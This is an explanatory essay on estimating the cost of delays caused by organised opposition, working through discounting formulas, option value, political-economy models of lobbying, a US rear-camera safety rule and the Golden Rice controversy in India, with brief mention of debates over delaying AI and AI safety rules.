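# Whether organised opposition causes costly delay to AI tools and to AI safety restrictions

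## What counts as delay, and how its cost is calculated

Organised opposition is coordinated action by a group to stop, slow or change a technology or a rule. Campaigners have opposed genetically modified (GM) crops, residents have opposed power stations, and manufacturers have opposed safety standards for their own products. Some of what they opposed would have done good while it was unavailable. The foregone benefit is that good minus the harm that would have come with it, and economists have tried to estimate it for half a century.

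Many sources claim that opposition causes large losses by delaying beneficial technology. The economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) claim that misguided regulation of Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply vitamin A, has caused the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2016), a think tank that favours genetically modified (GM) crops, estimates that restrictions on these crops could cost poorer countries up to $1.5 trillion through 2050. This is an advocate's upper bound for the combined effect of restrictions, and any one campaign would account for only part of it.

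Some people claim that artificial intelligence repeats the pattern, but they disagree about which delay is costly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder", as quoted by 404 Media. People who fear AI argue that the costly delay is the one that industry lobbying imposes on safety rules, including AI laws. Both sides need the same calculation to convert lost years into a cost.

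### Four outcomes of opposition

If opposition has any effect, the technology may arrive later, never arrive, go elsewhere, or take a different form. Only a later arrival is strictly a delay.

It is hard to tell whether a block is permanent. For example, ITIF reports that 19 European countries announced bans on growing GM crops in October 2015, but a later government can lift a ban. In practice, many blocks are delays of unknown length, and the analyst has to guess when they will end.

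When a company that cannot build in one county builds in the next, or a driverless taxi service kept out of one city opens in another, the first place loses what the second gains. The first place may lose a lot, but the world loses only the difference in value between the two sites, plus the cost of moving. A local study and a global study of the same refusal can therefore both be right and report very different costs.

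Opposition can also change the product. Extra tests may reveal a fault, or a protest may lead a company to choose a quieter or safer design. Or the change may only add expense. In either case, analysts miscalculate the cost of the delay if they assume that the original product simply arrived late.

### From a date to a sum of money

The length of a delay is the gap between the date the technology actually arrived and the date it would have arrived without the opposition. Nobody observed this second date, called the counterfactual date, so it has to be estimated, sometimes from a company's launch plan or a deadline in a statute. Plans and deadlines tend to be optimistic, so using them tends to overstate the length and cost of the delay.

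The next step is attribution, which means deciding how much of the delay the opposition caused and how much came from technical, financial or other problems. This is fairly easy when the causes follow one another, but much harder when they overlap. Suppose a lawsuit and a failed field trial both hold up a crop over the same two years. Without the lawsuit, the failed trial would still have held up the crop, so subtracting the delay that would have happened anyway leaves none to attribute to the lawsuit. The same calculation attributes none to the failed trial, even though the crop was two years late. An analyst can divide the two years between the causes by some convention, but the data don't determine which convention to use.

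The yearly benefit must be net of the product's running costs and of any accidents, side effects or pollution it would have caused. Analysts usually measure health effects in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that researchers weight at 0.2 counts as two. They then multiply DALYs by a money value to compare them with other costs and benefits, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of that value.

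Finally, a benefit counts for less the later it comes. Economists call the yearly rate at which its value falls the discount rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) start from 0.5% for impatience. They add 1.25 times an expected growth rate of 1.5%, because richer people gain less from an extra pound, and subtract 0.5% for the chance of a rare economic disaster. That gives 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign practice, they settle on 2%, then add 1% because the typical public project brings the most benefit when the economy is already doing well. The Treasury announced a cut on 4 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported. The United States cut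 its rate to 2% in November 2023, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* records, and withdrew that guidance in February 2025.

With these pieces in hand the formula is short. Let the technology yield a steady net benefit b each year, let r be the discount rate, and let the delay last d years. A benefit that starts today and never stops is worth b/r. If it starts d years from now it is worth only e^(−rd) times as much. The difference is the cost of the delay:

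loss = (b/r)(1 − e^(−rd))

Take a benefit of $100 million a year, a rate of 3% and a delay of five years. Then b/r is $3.33 billion, the bracket comes to 0.139, and the loss is about $464 million. It is less than $500 million because the later of the five missing years count for less. (The formula discounts continuously. Discounting once a year, at the end of each year, gives $458 million.)

Now suppose the product had technical faults until the end of year three, and opponents held it up only for the last two years. Their share of the cost is the value lost in years four and five, which is (b/r)(e^(−3r) − e^(−5r)), or about $177 million. The technical faults account for the other $287 million. Attributing all five years to opponents would overstate their share by a factor of 2.6.

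The same numbers put a price on the other outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the $100 million a year | Result at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrival | Starts five years late | Loss of $464 million |
| Permanent block | Never starts | Loss of $3.33 billion |
| Move | Starts on time elsewhere, at $90 million a year | Loss of $333 million worldwide |
| Changed product | Starts five years late, at $120 million a year | Gain of $109 million |

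A product redesign can make up for the delay that opposition causes, because the improvement is permanent while the delay loses only the benefits of the years it covers. At a 3% discount rate, a redesign that raises the yearly benefit by about 16% offsets a five-year wait. The opponents deserve credit for the improvement only if the company would not have made it anyway, so the attribution problem applies here too.

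The discount rate greatly affects the estimated cost of a permanent block but has little effect on that of a short delay. Lowering the rate to 1.5% raises the loss from a five-year delay from $464 million to $482 million, but it doubles the loss from a permanent block to $6.67 billion. A critic of a five-year estimate therefore usually has more reason to question the counterfactual date and the yearly benefit, which affect the result far more than the discount rate does.

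Benefits rarely start at their full level, because farmers take years to adopt a new seed, and patients a new drug. The formula still works if the analyst replaces b/r with the value of the whole stream, including the slow start. If benefits rise evenly to $100 million a year over ten years, a five-year delay costs about $401 million. The result also depends on the reference date. The $464 million is the loss valued at the start of the delay. An analyst who values the same loss at the end, adding interest instead of discounting, gets $539 million. Two published figures can therefore differ by that much even if the analysts agree on everything else.

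### The value of waiting

These calculations leave out what people may learn during the delay. If they learn whether the technology is safe, and a release could not be undone, then waiting has an option value, which is the benefit of holding off until that information arrives.

Suppose that a product has a 90% chance of yielding $100 million a year and a 10% chance of doing $400 million of harm a year, and that nobody can recall it after release. On average it yields $50 million a year, so releasing it immediately is worth $1.67 billion at a 3% discount rate. If a two-year trial would show whether the product is beneficial or harmful, waiting for the result and releasing only a beneficial product is worth $2.83 billion. The delay is therefore worth more than $1 billion, even though there is a 90% chance that it holds up a beneficial product.

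Either of two changes to the example reverses the answer. If the company can recall a bad product after two years, immediate release is worth $2.92 billion and beats waiting, because the company learns from the product's use. If nobody runs the trial, the company learns nothing in the two years and waiting loses $97 million. Anyone who defends delay as caution therefore has to show both that the step is hard to reverse and that somebody is finding something out in the meantime. Opponents often argue that the step is hard to reverse but just assume that somebody is using the time to learn.

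### Two possible errors

A regulator deciding on a new medicine can err by holding back a good drug or by letting through a harmful one. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long argued that it guards against letting through harmful drugs and neglects the other mistake. *Drug Evaluations* makes the same argument about the whole American system of drug testing. Writers often call the two mistakes "type I" and "type II", terms borrowed from statistics, but they disagree about which is which. Letting through a harmful drug is type I in the essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* and type II in a column in The Daily Signal, so it is safer to describe the mistakes in plain words.

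Critics argue that officials who want to keep their careers will lean towards delay because its victims are harder to identify. When a bad drug reaches the market, doctors can trace at least some of the people it hurt, newspapers write about them, and officials may lose their jobs. When a good drug stays off the market, people die of the disease they already had. Nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved, and their families have no reason to blame the regulator. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls this an "invisible graveyard".

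*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* gives a persuasive account of the regulator's incentives, but it does not establish how many people die because of delay. The figures it compares, perhaps hundreds of extra deaths from faster approval and thousands of lives saved, are only illustrative. Even with an incentive to be too slow, a regulator could move at about the right speed if companies push hard enough for faster approval.

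### The same formula for a safety rule

The formula applies to safety rules as well as products. For a safety rule, b is the harm the rule prevents in a year minus the cost of obeying it, and d is how long somebody delayed it. A rule about cameras in American cars is an example.

In 2008 Congress told the Transportation Department to issue a rear visibility standard by 2011, to prevent drivers from reversing over people, many of them small children. The rule came out in March 2014. The president of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the cost of the delay in human lives "could hardly be more clear" (Beech, Reuters, 2014). The road safety agency, NHTSA, attributed 210 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year to such crashes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NHTSA Orders All Cars to Have Rear View Safety Tech* (2014). At that rate, 630 people would have died over three years, but the delay would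 have caused far fewer deaths than that, because a camera does not prevent every such crash and the rule applied only to new vehicles.

The yearly net benefit, b, is a worse problem for the claim. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* lists the final rule's benefits at $595 million a year and its costs at $924 million. That makes b minus $329 million, so a three-year delay saved roughly $940 million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches the same conclusion from the agency's cost per life saved. That cost ran from about 1.5 to more than 3 times the official value of $6.1 million, or from about $9 million to more than $18 million. Someone who values a small child's life at more than that will still count the delay as a loss, and the formula cannot prove them wrong.

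The rule's estimated yearly cost also fell during the delay, from the $2.36 billion that the American Action Forum gives for the version first proposed to $1.44 billion less by the final text. Cheaper cameras can account for only part of that, because NHTSA's estimate for each vehicle fell proportionally much less, from $159–203 in 2013 to $132–142 in 2014. The most likely other cause is that carmakers were already fitting more cameras by choice. If so, part of the benefit arrived without the rule, and cameras were delayed less than the rule was.

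Sources also disagree about who caused the delay. 24/7 Wall St. attributes much of it to carmakers' worries about cost. Their trade association did argue against the rule. It said in a presentation, to which Public Citizen published a rebuttal, that cameras were not cost-effective and that mirrors were sufficient. But New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that when the Transportation Secretary postponed the rule again in 2012, he cited a need for more research, and the industry said it had not sought the delay. Cato attributes the delay to the agency's own analysis, while the American Action Forum considers the reasons still open to debate. So even if we assume that the rule would have met its statutory deadline without opposition, opponents may have caused most of the three-year delay or very little of it.

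When a safety rule is delayed, the victims can be more visible than the people who would pay for an unnecessary rule. New Hampshire Public Radio describes a campaign group that posts photographs of children killed by reversing cars, while nobody sees the people who would pay for such a rule a hundred-odd dollars at a time. This applies only to accidents that already happen. A disaster that has never occurred has no victims to photograph, and the yearly benefit of a rule against it is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. For public projects that pay off mainly in catastrophes, such as preparations for a pandemic, Freeman and Groom recommend the lower discount rate of 1.5%, but over a few years of delay that adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the probability. For example, a rule might cost $40 million a year to obey and guard against a $100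 billion disaster. At a 3% discount rate, a five-year delay loses $279 million if the rule cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by one in a thousand, but saves $139 million if it cuts the chance by one in ten thousand.

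## Theories of why opponents can hold up a technology

When a technology does more good than harm, its supporters have more to gain than its opponents have to lose. Political economists have several explanations for why the supporters still often don't win.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a new machine costs 1,000 workers $20,000 a year each and saves ten million customers $5 a year each. In total, the customers gain $50 million and the workers lose $20 million, but hardly any customer will campaign for $5, and each can leave the work to others. Drivers' unions that oppose driverless taxis have the same advantage over passengers. Consumers also gain from GM crops through lower prices, which made up 10–40% of the total benefit according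 to an estimate cited in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015). But crops make up a small share of household spending, and shoppers are too dispersed to have much political influence.

People who lose from a new technology often have skills or equipment that it would make less valuable. The economic historian Joel Mokyr collected cases of craftsmen who used politics to protect such assets. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) recounts one from 1561, when Nuremberg's city council, under the influence of a metalworkers' guild, moved against a coppersmith who had improved the lathe. In *Barriers to Riches* (2000), the economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott argue that such protection, repeated across many industries, explains much of why some countries stay poor.

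*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) uses a model to show that a majority of voters can also choose such protection. In the model, people live for three periods and every generation is the same size. Some people train in one technology for two periods and manage it in the third, while the rest are labourers all their lives. Everyone votes on whether the young may train in the newest technology. Managers and second-period trainees vote no, because young people who train in it cannot work for them. The young vote yes, as do older labourers, who face less competition for work while some of the young are training. With each generation's size set to 1 and a share φ of it on the managerial path, 2φ people vote no and 3 − 2φ vote yes, so the training is allowed as long as φ is below three quarters.

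Once the economy has stagnated, everyone past youth has trained in the old technology. The old then vote against change, and the middle-aged have the deciding votes. A ban on new technology lowers middle-aged workers' wages now but raises their pay later, when they are managers. In the examples that Krusell and Rios-Rull compute, the same economy can end up growing or stagnating permanently, depending on the skills people have at the start.

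Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson focus more on power than on income. In their model, which Comin and Hobijn summarise, political elites block technologies that would weaken their hold on government. They do so most when political competition is moderate, because an elite without rivals has little to fear from change, and one with strong rivals would risk losing power if it let the economy fall behind.

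Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) adds motives that are harder to value in money. From cases such as coffee, margarine and recorded music, he argues that people resist a technology when they expect to lose by it, and that they may fear for their way of life or identity as well as their income. Such fears can hold up a technology even if they are mistaken. Economists who model India's delay of Golden Rice treat them as a cost that the government perceives.

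### When blocking pays

Comin and Hobijn (2006) built a simple lobbying model that gives both what it costs to block a new technology and the most that anyone would pay to do so. The model has a legislator, a producer of an old technology, a producer of a new one, and three periods. In period 1 only the old technology exists, and its producer can offer the legislator money to regulate the new one heavily when it arrives in period 2. In period 3 the new technology becomes cheaper to produce.

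The regulation is worth buying only if it makes customers stay with the old technology. Let d be the number of times more output the new technology yields from the same inputs, a the unit cost of inputs for either technology in period 2, and τ the cost that regulation adds to the new one. The last term, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to extra input. Customers switch in spite of the regulation if

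d × (a / (a + τ))^α ≥ 1

If α = 0.5 and a regulation doubles the unit cost, customers switch only to a technology that is at least 1.41 times as productive. The regulation holds up a technology that is 20% more productive. It can't stop one that is twice as productive, so nobody would pay for the regulation in that case.

The legislator has a price too. Being in office is worth b each period. Passing the regulation costs S, which stands for trouble with the courts and other institutions. It may also anger voters, so the legislator counts on only a fraction β of the value of the two later periods. The contribution has to cover both losses:

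contribution ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

The old producer will pay no more for the block than the profit it would earn by keeping the market in period 2. Suppose office is worth $10 million a period and S is $3 million. In a democracy where β is 0.8, the block costs $7 million. A dictator faces no voters, so β is 1 and the block costs $3 million. A producer who expects $5 million in profit would buy the block from the dictator but not from the elected legislator. If many small firms compete hard in the old industry, they earn too little profit to buy it from either.

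By period 3, the new technology is so cheap that customers choose it even with the regulation in place, so blocking it is no longer worthwhile. Comin and Hobijn assume this because they think political barriers do not hold back technologies forever. In their 2005 draft, they also consider what happens without this assumption. The regulation can then deter new producers from setting up, so no rival lobby forms to demand its repeal and the delay becomes permanent.

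### Paying off the losers

In the machine example, charging each customer $2 would fully compensate the workers and leave every customer $3 better off. Both sides would prefer this to blocking the machine, so a theory must explain why such deals are rare.

Comin and Hobijn think the main obstacle to compensating the old producers is timing. The old producers lobby before the new technology arrives, when the firms that would compensate them do not yet exist. A benefactor could borrow the money and pay them in advance, but the new firms would have no reason to take on the debt later. The old producers could instead accept a promise of later payment, but by the time it fell due, the technology would have spread, they would have lost their influence, and the new firms could refuse to pay. The old producers could hardly sue, since their side of the contract would be a promise to refrain from what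 may be bribery. Shares in the new firms would not solve the problem, because the firms could later issue more shares and dilute them.

A government could tax the winners and pay the losers, but it may not be able to commit its successors to keep paying. Krusell and Rios-Rull leave transfers out of their model for this reason, and they concede that including them could change the result. If candidates could credibly promise compensation, one should be able to defeat the ban by proposing growth with payments to the losers.

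Paying the losers in full before the technology arrives would reassure them, but the winners would then need a guarantee that the losers won't take the money and start lobbying again. Instalments help if each side can still retaliate until the last payment. A union with a long contract can more easily enforce such a deal than workers who will have left the industry. Compensation is less useful when opponents want to protect their power or identity. A ruler who gives up power also gives up the means of enforcing any promise made in return, and people who object to a technology because it threatens their identity may find an offer of payment insulting.

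### A test on twenty technologies

No record exists of two centuries of lobbying, so Comin and Hobijn look for its effects. If producers who use older technologies do block new ones, institutions that make legislators easy to influence should slow a new technology that competes closely with an older one, and have little effect on one that doesn't. In nineteenth-century China, for example, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic opposed the railway, and builders struggled to get permits. By the end of the century, China had 829 km of track. Spain had about 13 times as much in one-nineteenth of China's area, although it was roughly as autocratic until 1875. Comin and Hobijn attribute this to Spain having no navigable rivers, and so no canal interests to oppose railways. But China was also poorer and had been through a vast civil war.

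The test itself covers 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. Comin and Hobijn measured how widely each country used each technology, for example telephones per person or tons of steel by a given process relative to national output, and averaged the figures over five years. They then estimated an equation of this form:

diffusion = technology-and-year effects + controls + p × institutions + q × institutions × close predecessor

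The technology-and-year effects remove anything that made a technology, such as the telephone, spread everywhere at the same time. The controls are income, schooling and electricity production. The term of interest is q, the extra effect that institutions have on technologies with a close predecessor. Good government might speed up the spread of every technology, but this would distort q only if the effect were larger for those with close predecessors.

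All four institutions had the predicted effect. Compared with other technologies, those with a close predecessor spread more slowly under military rule and where the legislature was independent of the executive. They spread faster in democracies and where the courts were effective. In the model, an independent legislature slows adoption because it answers to fewer people when it sells a regulation, although such independence is usually considered good. The published article, by Comin and Hobijn (2009), has the same main finding.

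The 2006 draft also estimates that lobbying accounts for about half of the observed variation in how far technologies with a predecessor had spread. Comin and Hobijn get this figure by comparing a variance of 0.9 with a "dispersion" of 0.46, so it holds only if the dispersion is also a variance. Either way, the figure is a share of the differences between countries and periods and can't be converted into years of delay.

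When they allow each country to have its own lasting tendency to adopt technologies that have a predecessor more quickly or slowly than the rest, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half and lose statistical significance, and only the effect of legislative independence remains. The effect of military rule stays significant if they count only old industries that were costly to enter, which are the ones with profits to protect. Their measure of the courts comes from 1980–83, but they apply it to the whole two centuries.

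Much also depends on which earlier technologies count as close predecessors. Comin and Hobijn searched historical studies for the improvement each technology brought, and some of their decisions are debatable.

| Technology | Improvement on its predecessor | Close predecessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Steamships | 20% faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893 | Yes |
| Mobile phones | About a third more productive | Yes |
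| Telephones | Tasks took up to three times less time | Yes |
| Aeroplanes | Up to four or five times faster by 1940 | Yes |
| Industrial robots | Up to four times more productive | No |
| Telegraph | Message time cut about 3,000-fold | No |

Robots are in the "no" group partly because they also made manufacturing more flexible. Aeroplanes are in the other group, although they brought a gain in speed that was at least as large. Comin and Hobijn varied the doubtful cases and say that no single technology drives the result.

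So the test is good evidence that, in rich countries, something about weak political checks slows technologies that threaten an existing industry. The evidence that lobbying is the cause is indirect. The test also doesn't capture cases where elites block a technology to stay in power, and Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that this could make their estimate too low. It has little bearing on campaigners who have no product to protect, such as most of the groups that oppose GM crops.

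### Supporters lobby too

In Comin and Hobijn's model, the producer of the old technology has influence over the legislator before the new technology has any producers. GM crops had powerful producers from the start, but the United States and Europe still regulated them very differently. Zilberman and colleagues, who favour the crops, attribute the difference to which interests were stronger in each place.

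The main developers of genetically engineered crops, such as Monsanto, were American, so the US government had an export industry to promote. The farm lobby was mostly on the same side. In Europe the technology was an import, and it threatened European pesticide makers because a crop that resists insects needs less spraying. Around 2000, farm chemical sales fell by about 10% as farmers spent the money on engineered seed instead. Zilberman and colleagues suggest that the European pesticide makers supported restrictions, at least until they could catch up. This is an inference from what the companies stood to lose, and it needs lobbying records to support it.

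Timing also mattered. Attitudes on the two continents were similar before the 1990s, and an engineered tomato went on sale in both with little objection. Then mad cow disease destroyed many Europeans' trust in food regulators, just as Monsanto was promoting crops whose benefits went to farmers and seed companies. By 1999 Europe had in practice stopped growing new engineered crops. The restrictions outlasted the scare because consumers and producers had adapted to them and opposed any change. If this account is right, a well-timed campaign can have effects long after it ends, but it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the campaigners and how much to mad cow disease.

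Supporters of a technology have won some of these contests by persuading voters. About 80% of Californians initially backed a proposal to require labels on engineered food, but voters rejected it after the proposal's opponents, including mainstream food distributors, advertised how much it would cost. Companies that sell a new technology may also want it regulated. Large biotech firms are more likely than small ones to favour strict approval procedures, because they can afford them and their smaller competitors can't.

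Opponents can sometimes hold up a technology without a legislator's help. McDonald's was the largest buyer of American potatoes when Monsanto introduced a genetically engineered variety. Activists were prepared to picket its restaurants. McDonald's declined to buy the potatoes, and Monsanto gave up the variety. A few campaigners succeeded because one company could close off most of the market.

### What the theories leave open

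These models all assume that the blocked technology was beneficial, so they can't establish whether it was. An incumbent has the same reason to fight a harmful rival as a useful one, so the fact that opponents are protecting their income doesn't show whether the technology is beneficial. Comin and Hobijn's examples of vested interests include General Motors, which played a part in replacing more than 100 electric transit systems with its own buses. If the buses were the new technology, the vested interest was promoting it. A successful block also doesn't show that politics has failed. In the model, a legislator loses little by blocking a technology when voters don't punish the block, and voters may not punish it because they don't understand the technology or because they are right to be wary. The legislator also learns nothing by waiting, unlike in models of when waiting is worthwhile.

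The theories also don't establish how long a delay lasted. A period in a model has no fixed length, and historical estimates vary widely with the country used as the counterfactual. By Comin and Hobijn's figures, Japan had as much railway in 1889 as China had in 1899, a gap of ten years. The gap was 37 years for Portugal and 45 for Spain, and any of the three could serve as the counterfactual. Comin and Hobijn also repeat a claim that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by 20 years. The first press in Paris opened in 1470, about 20 years after Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, so the claim is true only if Paris would otherwise have had a press almost at once.

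## Golden Rice in India: a calculated cost of delay

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists produced a prototype that also makes it in the grain by inserting two genes that restart the process there. The beta-carotene colours the grain yellow, hence the name Golden Rice. Breeders aim to supply a full day's vitamin A in 100–200 g of rice, about what a child in a rice-eating region eats in a day.

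*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five lack vitamin A. Each year 250,000–500,000 children go blind as a result, and more than half of them die within a year. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, which makes common infections more dangerous. In India it causes the loss of about 2.3 million years of healthy life (DALYs) each year.

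Greenpeace and other opponents argued that a two-year-old would have to eat 3 kg of Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A, that cheaper remedies exist, and that the project is a ploy to ease the introduction of other engineered crops. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the 3 kg figure assumes a child gets no vitamin A from any other food. They add that supplements and fortified foods have been available for years without solving the problem.

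They rely partly on a 2012 feeding trial for evidence that children absorb the beta-carotene. The journal later retracted the paper on the trial, mainly over ethics approval and parents' consent. A more relevant objection, from a critical essay on the Food Revolution Network's website, is that the children in the trial were well nourished and ate balanced meals with 20% of the energy from fat, which helps the body absorb beta-carotene. Malnourished children may absorb less.

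### Launch now or wait

Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that Golden Rice is worth far more than it costs, yet at the time no government had approved it for planting. They conclude that governments must see some further cost, which they call the perceived cost, Gc. It can include a sincere fear of harm, worry about re-election or the prospect of side-payments. Nobody can observe it directly.

In their model the government can launch the crop now or wait to find out whether the fear is justified. The answer arrives at an unknown time, at a rate of h per year, so h = 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. With probability q the fear proves unfounded, and the government launches the crop then. Otherwise it never does. If NPV is the discounted value of the crop's benefits minus its ordinary costs, and μ is the discount rate, the two choices are worth:

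launch now = NPV − Gc

wait = q × NPV × h / (μ + h)

The fraction h / (μ + h) is the average present value of a dollar that arrives at the same time as the answer. Waiting is the better choice if Gc is above the threshold that makes the two equal:

Gc* = NPV × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

The inputs for India come from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study by Stein and colleagues. The crop saves 5.57 million discounted DALYs over an indefinite period starting in 2002, worth $2.78 billion at $500 each. Subtracting $15.6 million for a publicity campaign and $4.3 million for maintaining the varieties leaves an NPV of $2.76 billion. With μ at 2.955%, h at 0.1 and q at 0.5, the fraction in the formula is 0.07955 / 0.12955, or 0.614, and the threshold is about $1.7 billion.

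The $1.7 billion is the benefit the government gives up by waiting. An immediate launch is worth $2.76 billion before subtracting the perceived cost. Waiting is worth $1.07 billion, because the crop comes late if the fear is unfounded and never comes if it is justified. Wesseler and Zilberman reason that a government that waits anyway must fear a cost of at least that $1.7 billion.

The formula counts the whole of Gc as a cost of launching immediately, although the government sees a 50% chance that the fear is unfounded. The $1.7 billion is therefore better read as the average of a $3.4 billion cost if the fear is justified and no cost if it isn't. This reading also fits the assumption that a justified fear stops the crop for good, because a government would still launch a crop worth $2.76 billion if the confirmed cost were $1.7 billion, but not if it were $3.4 billion.

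Nobody measured q either. The threshold would fall to $0.84 billion if the government thought the fear 90% likely to prove unfounded, and rise to $2.55 billion if it thought this 10% likely. When Wesseler and Zilberman assume that the crop is sure to arrive eventually and only the date is uncertain, the threshold is $631 million, so setting q at 0.5 accounts for more than $1 billion of the result.

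### Three different results

The study reports three results, which are easy to confuse.

| Result | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Foregone benefit | $707 million | What India loses by launching in 2012 instead of 2002 |
| Perceived cost | $1.7 billion | The smallest feared cost that would justify waiting |
| Lost health | 1.4 million DALYs (2.0 million undiscounted) | The health lost through the same ten-year delay |

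The general delay formula gives a foregone benefit of $2.76 billion × (1 − e^(−0.2955)), or $707 million. The 1.425 million DALYs lost are the same loss measured in health. At $500 each, they come to $712 million, and postponing the crop's costs offsets about $5 million of that. The perceived cost, which Wesseler and Zilberman also express as $199 million a year for ten years, describes what the government must have believed, so adding it to the foregone benefit would make no sense.

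Only the perceived cost reaches the "billions of dollars" that Wesseler and Zilberman claim in their 2016 reply to critics. The foregone benefit in their main calculation is well under $1 billion. Their optimistic scenario, with a threshold of $11.6 billion, supports the claim better, because the same formulas then put the foregone benefit of a ten-year delay at about $4.8 billion. A higher value per DALY would also raise the foregone benefit, because the programme costs so little that tripling the $500 per DALY would roughly triple the loss.

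In the pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice saves 204,000 DALYs a year, about 9% of the 2.3 million that India loses to vitamin A deficiency. The study also mentions 71,600 child deaths a year. These must be the deaths that the deficiency causes, not the number the rice would prevent, because they alone would account for most of the 2.3 million DALYs. If deaths fell by the same 9%, the rice would prevent about 6,400 a year.

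### When the health losses occur

Wesseler and Zilberman describe the DALYs as lost "over the past decade", meaning 2002–2012. The undiscounted total of 2.04 million is exactly ten years at 204,000 a year, so that many could have been lost in the decade only if Indians had switched to Golden Rice at full scale on the first day. But their model has farmers adopting the seed gradually, along an S-shaped curve.

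The total can still be correct, but over a longer period, because a ten-year delay moves the whole adoption curve ten years later. Suppose the crop spreads steadily over 15 years. In 2012, a crop launched on time in 2002 would have reached two thirds of its full effect, while a crop launched that year would be starting from nothing. The late crop would trail until 2027, and much of the loss would fall in those years. Once both have spread fully, the total loss is ten years of full benefits, whatever the shape of the curve.

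The study's discounted total roughly indicates how slow the adoption is. If the crop saved 204,000 DALYs a year from the first day, the discounted total would be 6.9 million, but the study's total is 5.57 million. A steady rise in annual savings over about 15 years would produce that difference. On that assumption, an on-time launch would have saved about 0.7 million undiscounted DALYs by 2012, a third of the figure given for the decade. The remaining losses would come later, and a faster rollout after 2012 could have avoided some of them.

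### Why a late objection can be effective

Wesseler and Zilberman also conclude that opponents gain most by raising new fears when a decision is near. A government that expects an answer soon gives up little by waiting for it, so a smaller fear is enough to make it wait. With the other inputs unchanged, the perceived cost needed to make a government wait is $1.90 billion if the expected wait is 20 years, $1.70 billion if it is ten years, $1.46 billion if it is two years and $1.42 billion if it is one year.

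Most of the effect therefore comes from shortening a very long wait. Shortening the wait from two years to one lowers the required fear by less than 3%. The model's waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a government that expected to wait ten years and has already waited nine still expects to wait another ten. The conclusion comes from comparing governments with different values of h, and Wesseler and Zilberman leave other distributions to later research.

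A new objection may also change h. Waiting does more harm the longer a claim takes to check, so a government that follows the model should be less willing to wait a decade for a result than a few months. Opponents would gain most from an alarming claim that seems likely to be settled soon. The model assumes that the answer arrives even if nobody pays for a study, so it can justify waiting while nobody is investigating the claim.

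### Opposition as a residual

Wesseler and Zilberman call the forgone benefit of a delay "the economic power of the opposition". They calculate what the crop is worth, observe that India did not have it, and attribute the loss to opponents. The calculation does not measure opposition, because it includes no count of protests, lawsuits or meetings with ministers, and no comparison between places with stronger and weaker campaigns.

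The formula would give the same $1.7 billion for a country with no campaigners that received the crop ten years late because its breeders struggled. Slow officials or a ministry that cared little about the health of poor children would also leave a gap. Such indifference would also undermine the threshold itself, because a government that values a DALY at less than $500 gives up less by waiting, so a smaller fear would explain its behaviour.

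India's treatment of other engineered crops is better evidence that opposition mattered. *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024), an article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, says India has allowed farmers to grow engineered cotton but no engineered food crop. India stopped an insect-resistant eggplant in 2010, and its Supreme Court temporarily halted engineered mustard. In their reply, Wesseler and Zilberman cite the eggplant and say India does not even consider Golden Rice because of heavy domestic opposition. A finished Golden Rice would probably have met the same resistance, but this evidence does not show when it would have been finished.

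A newer estimate has also been used to blame opponents for the harm from delay. The policy researcher Abi Olvera calculated that delay has killed about 106,000 children in 11 rice-eating countries and left another 210,000 to 425,000 blind. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) attributes the deaths to Greenpeace in its headline. Olvera's estimate of the harm may be fair, but it can't show who caused the delay.

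### When the crop would have been ready

The model starts in 2002, three years after the prototype. In their reply, Wesseler and Zilberman say they based this date on what experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers expected. But scientists kept developing lines with more beta-carotene after 1999, and the various forms of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms per gram. A crop launched in 2002 would have had to use the early lines, so its benefit in the first years may have been well below the study's figure.

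Other engineered crops took much longer than three years. According to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, HIZ039, a rice engineered to contain extra iron and zinc, entered confined tests in the Philippines in June 2020 and received its planting permit in April 2026. At a 2026 seminar, a former dean of public health said the safety assessment of engineered crops takes 10 to 14 years, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) from ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes such crops. Counting from 1999, Golden Rice's assessment would then have ended between 2009 and 2013.

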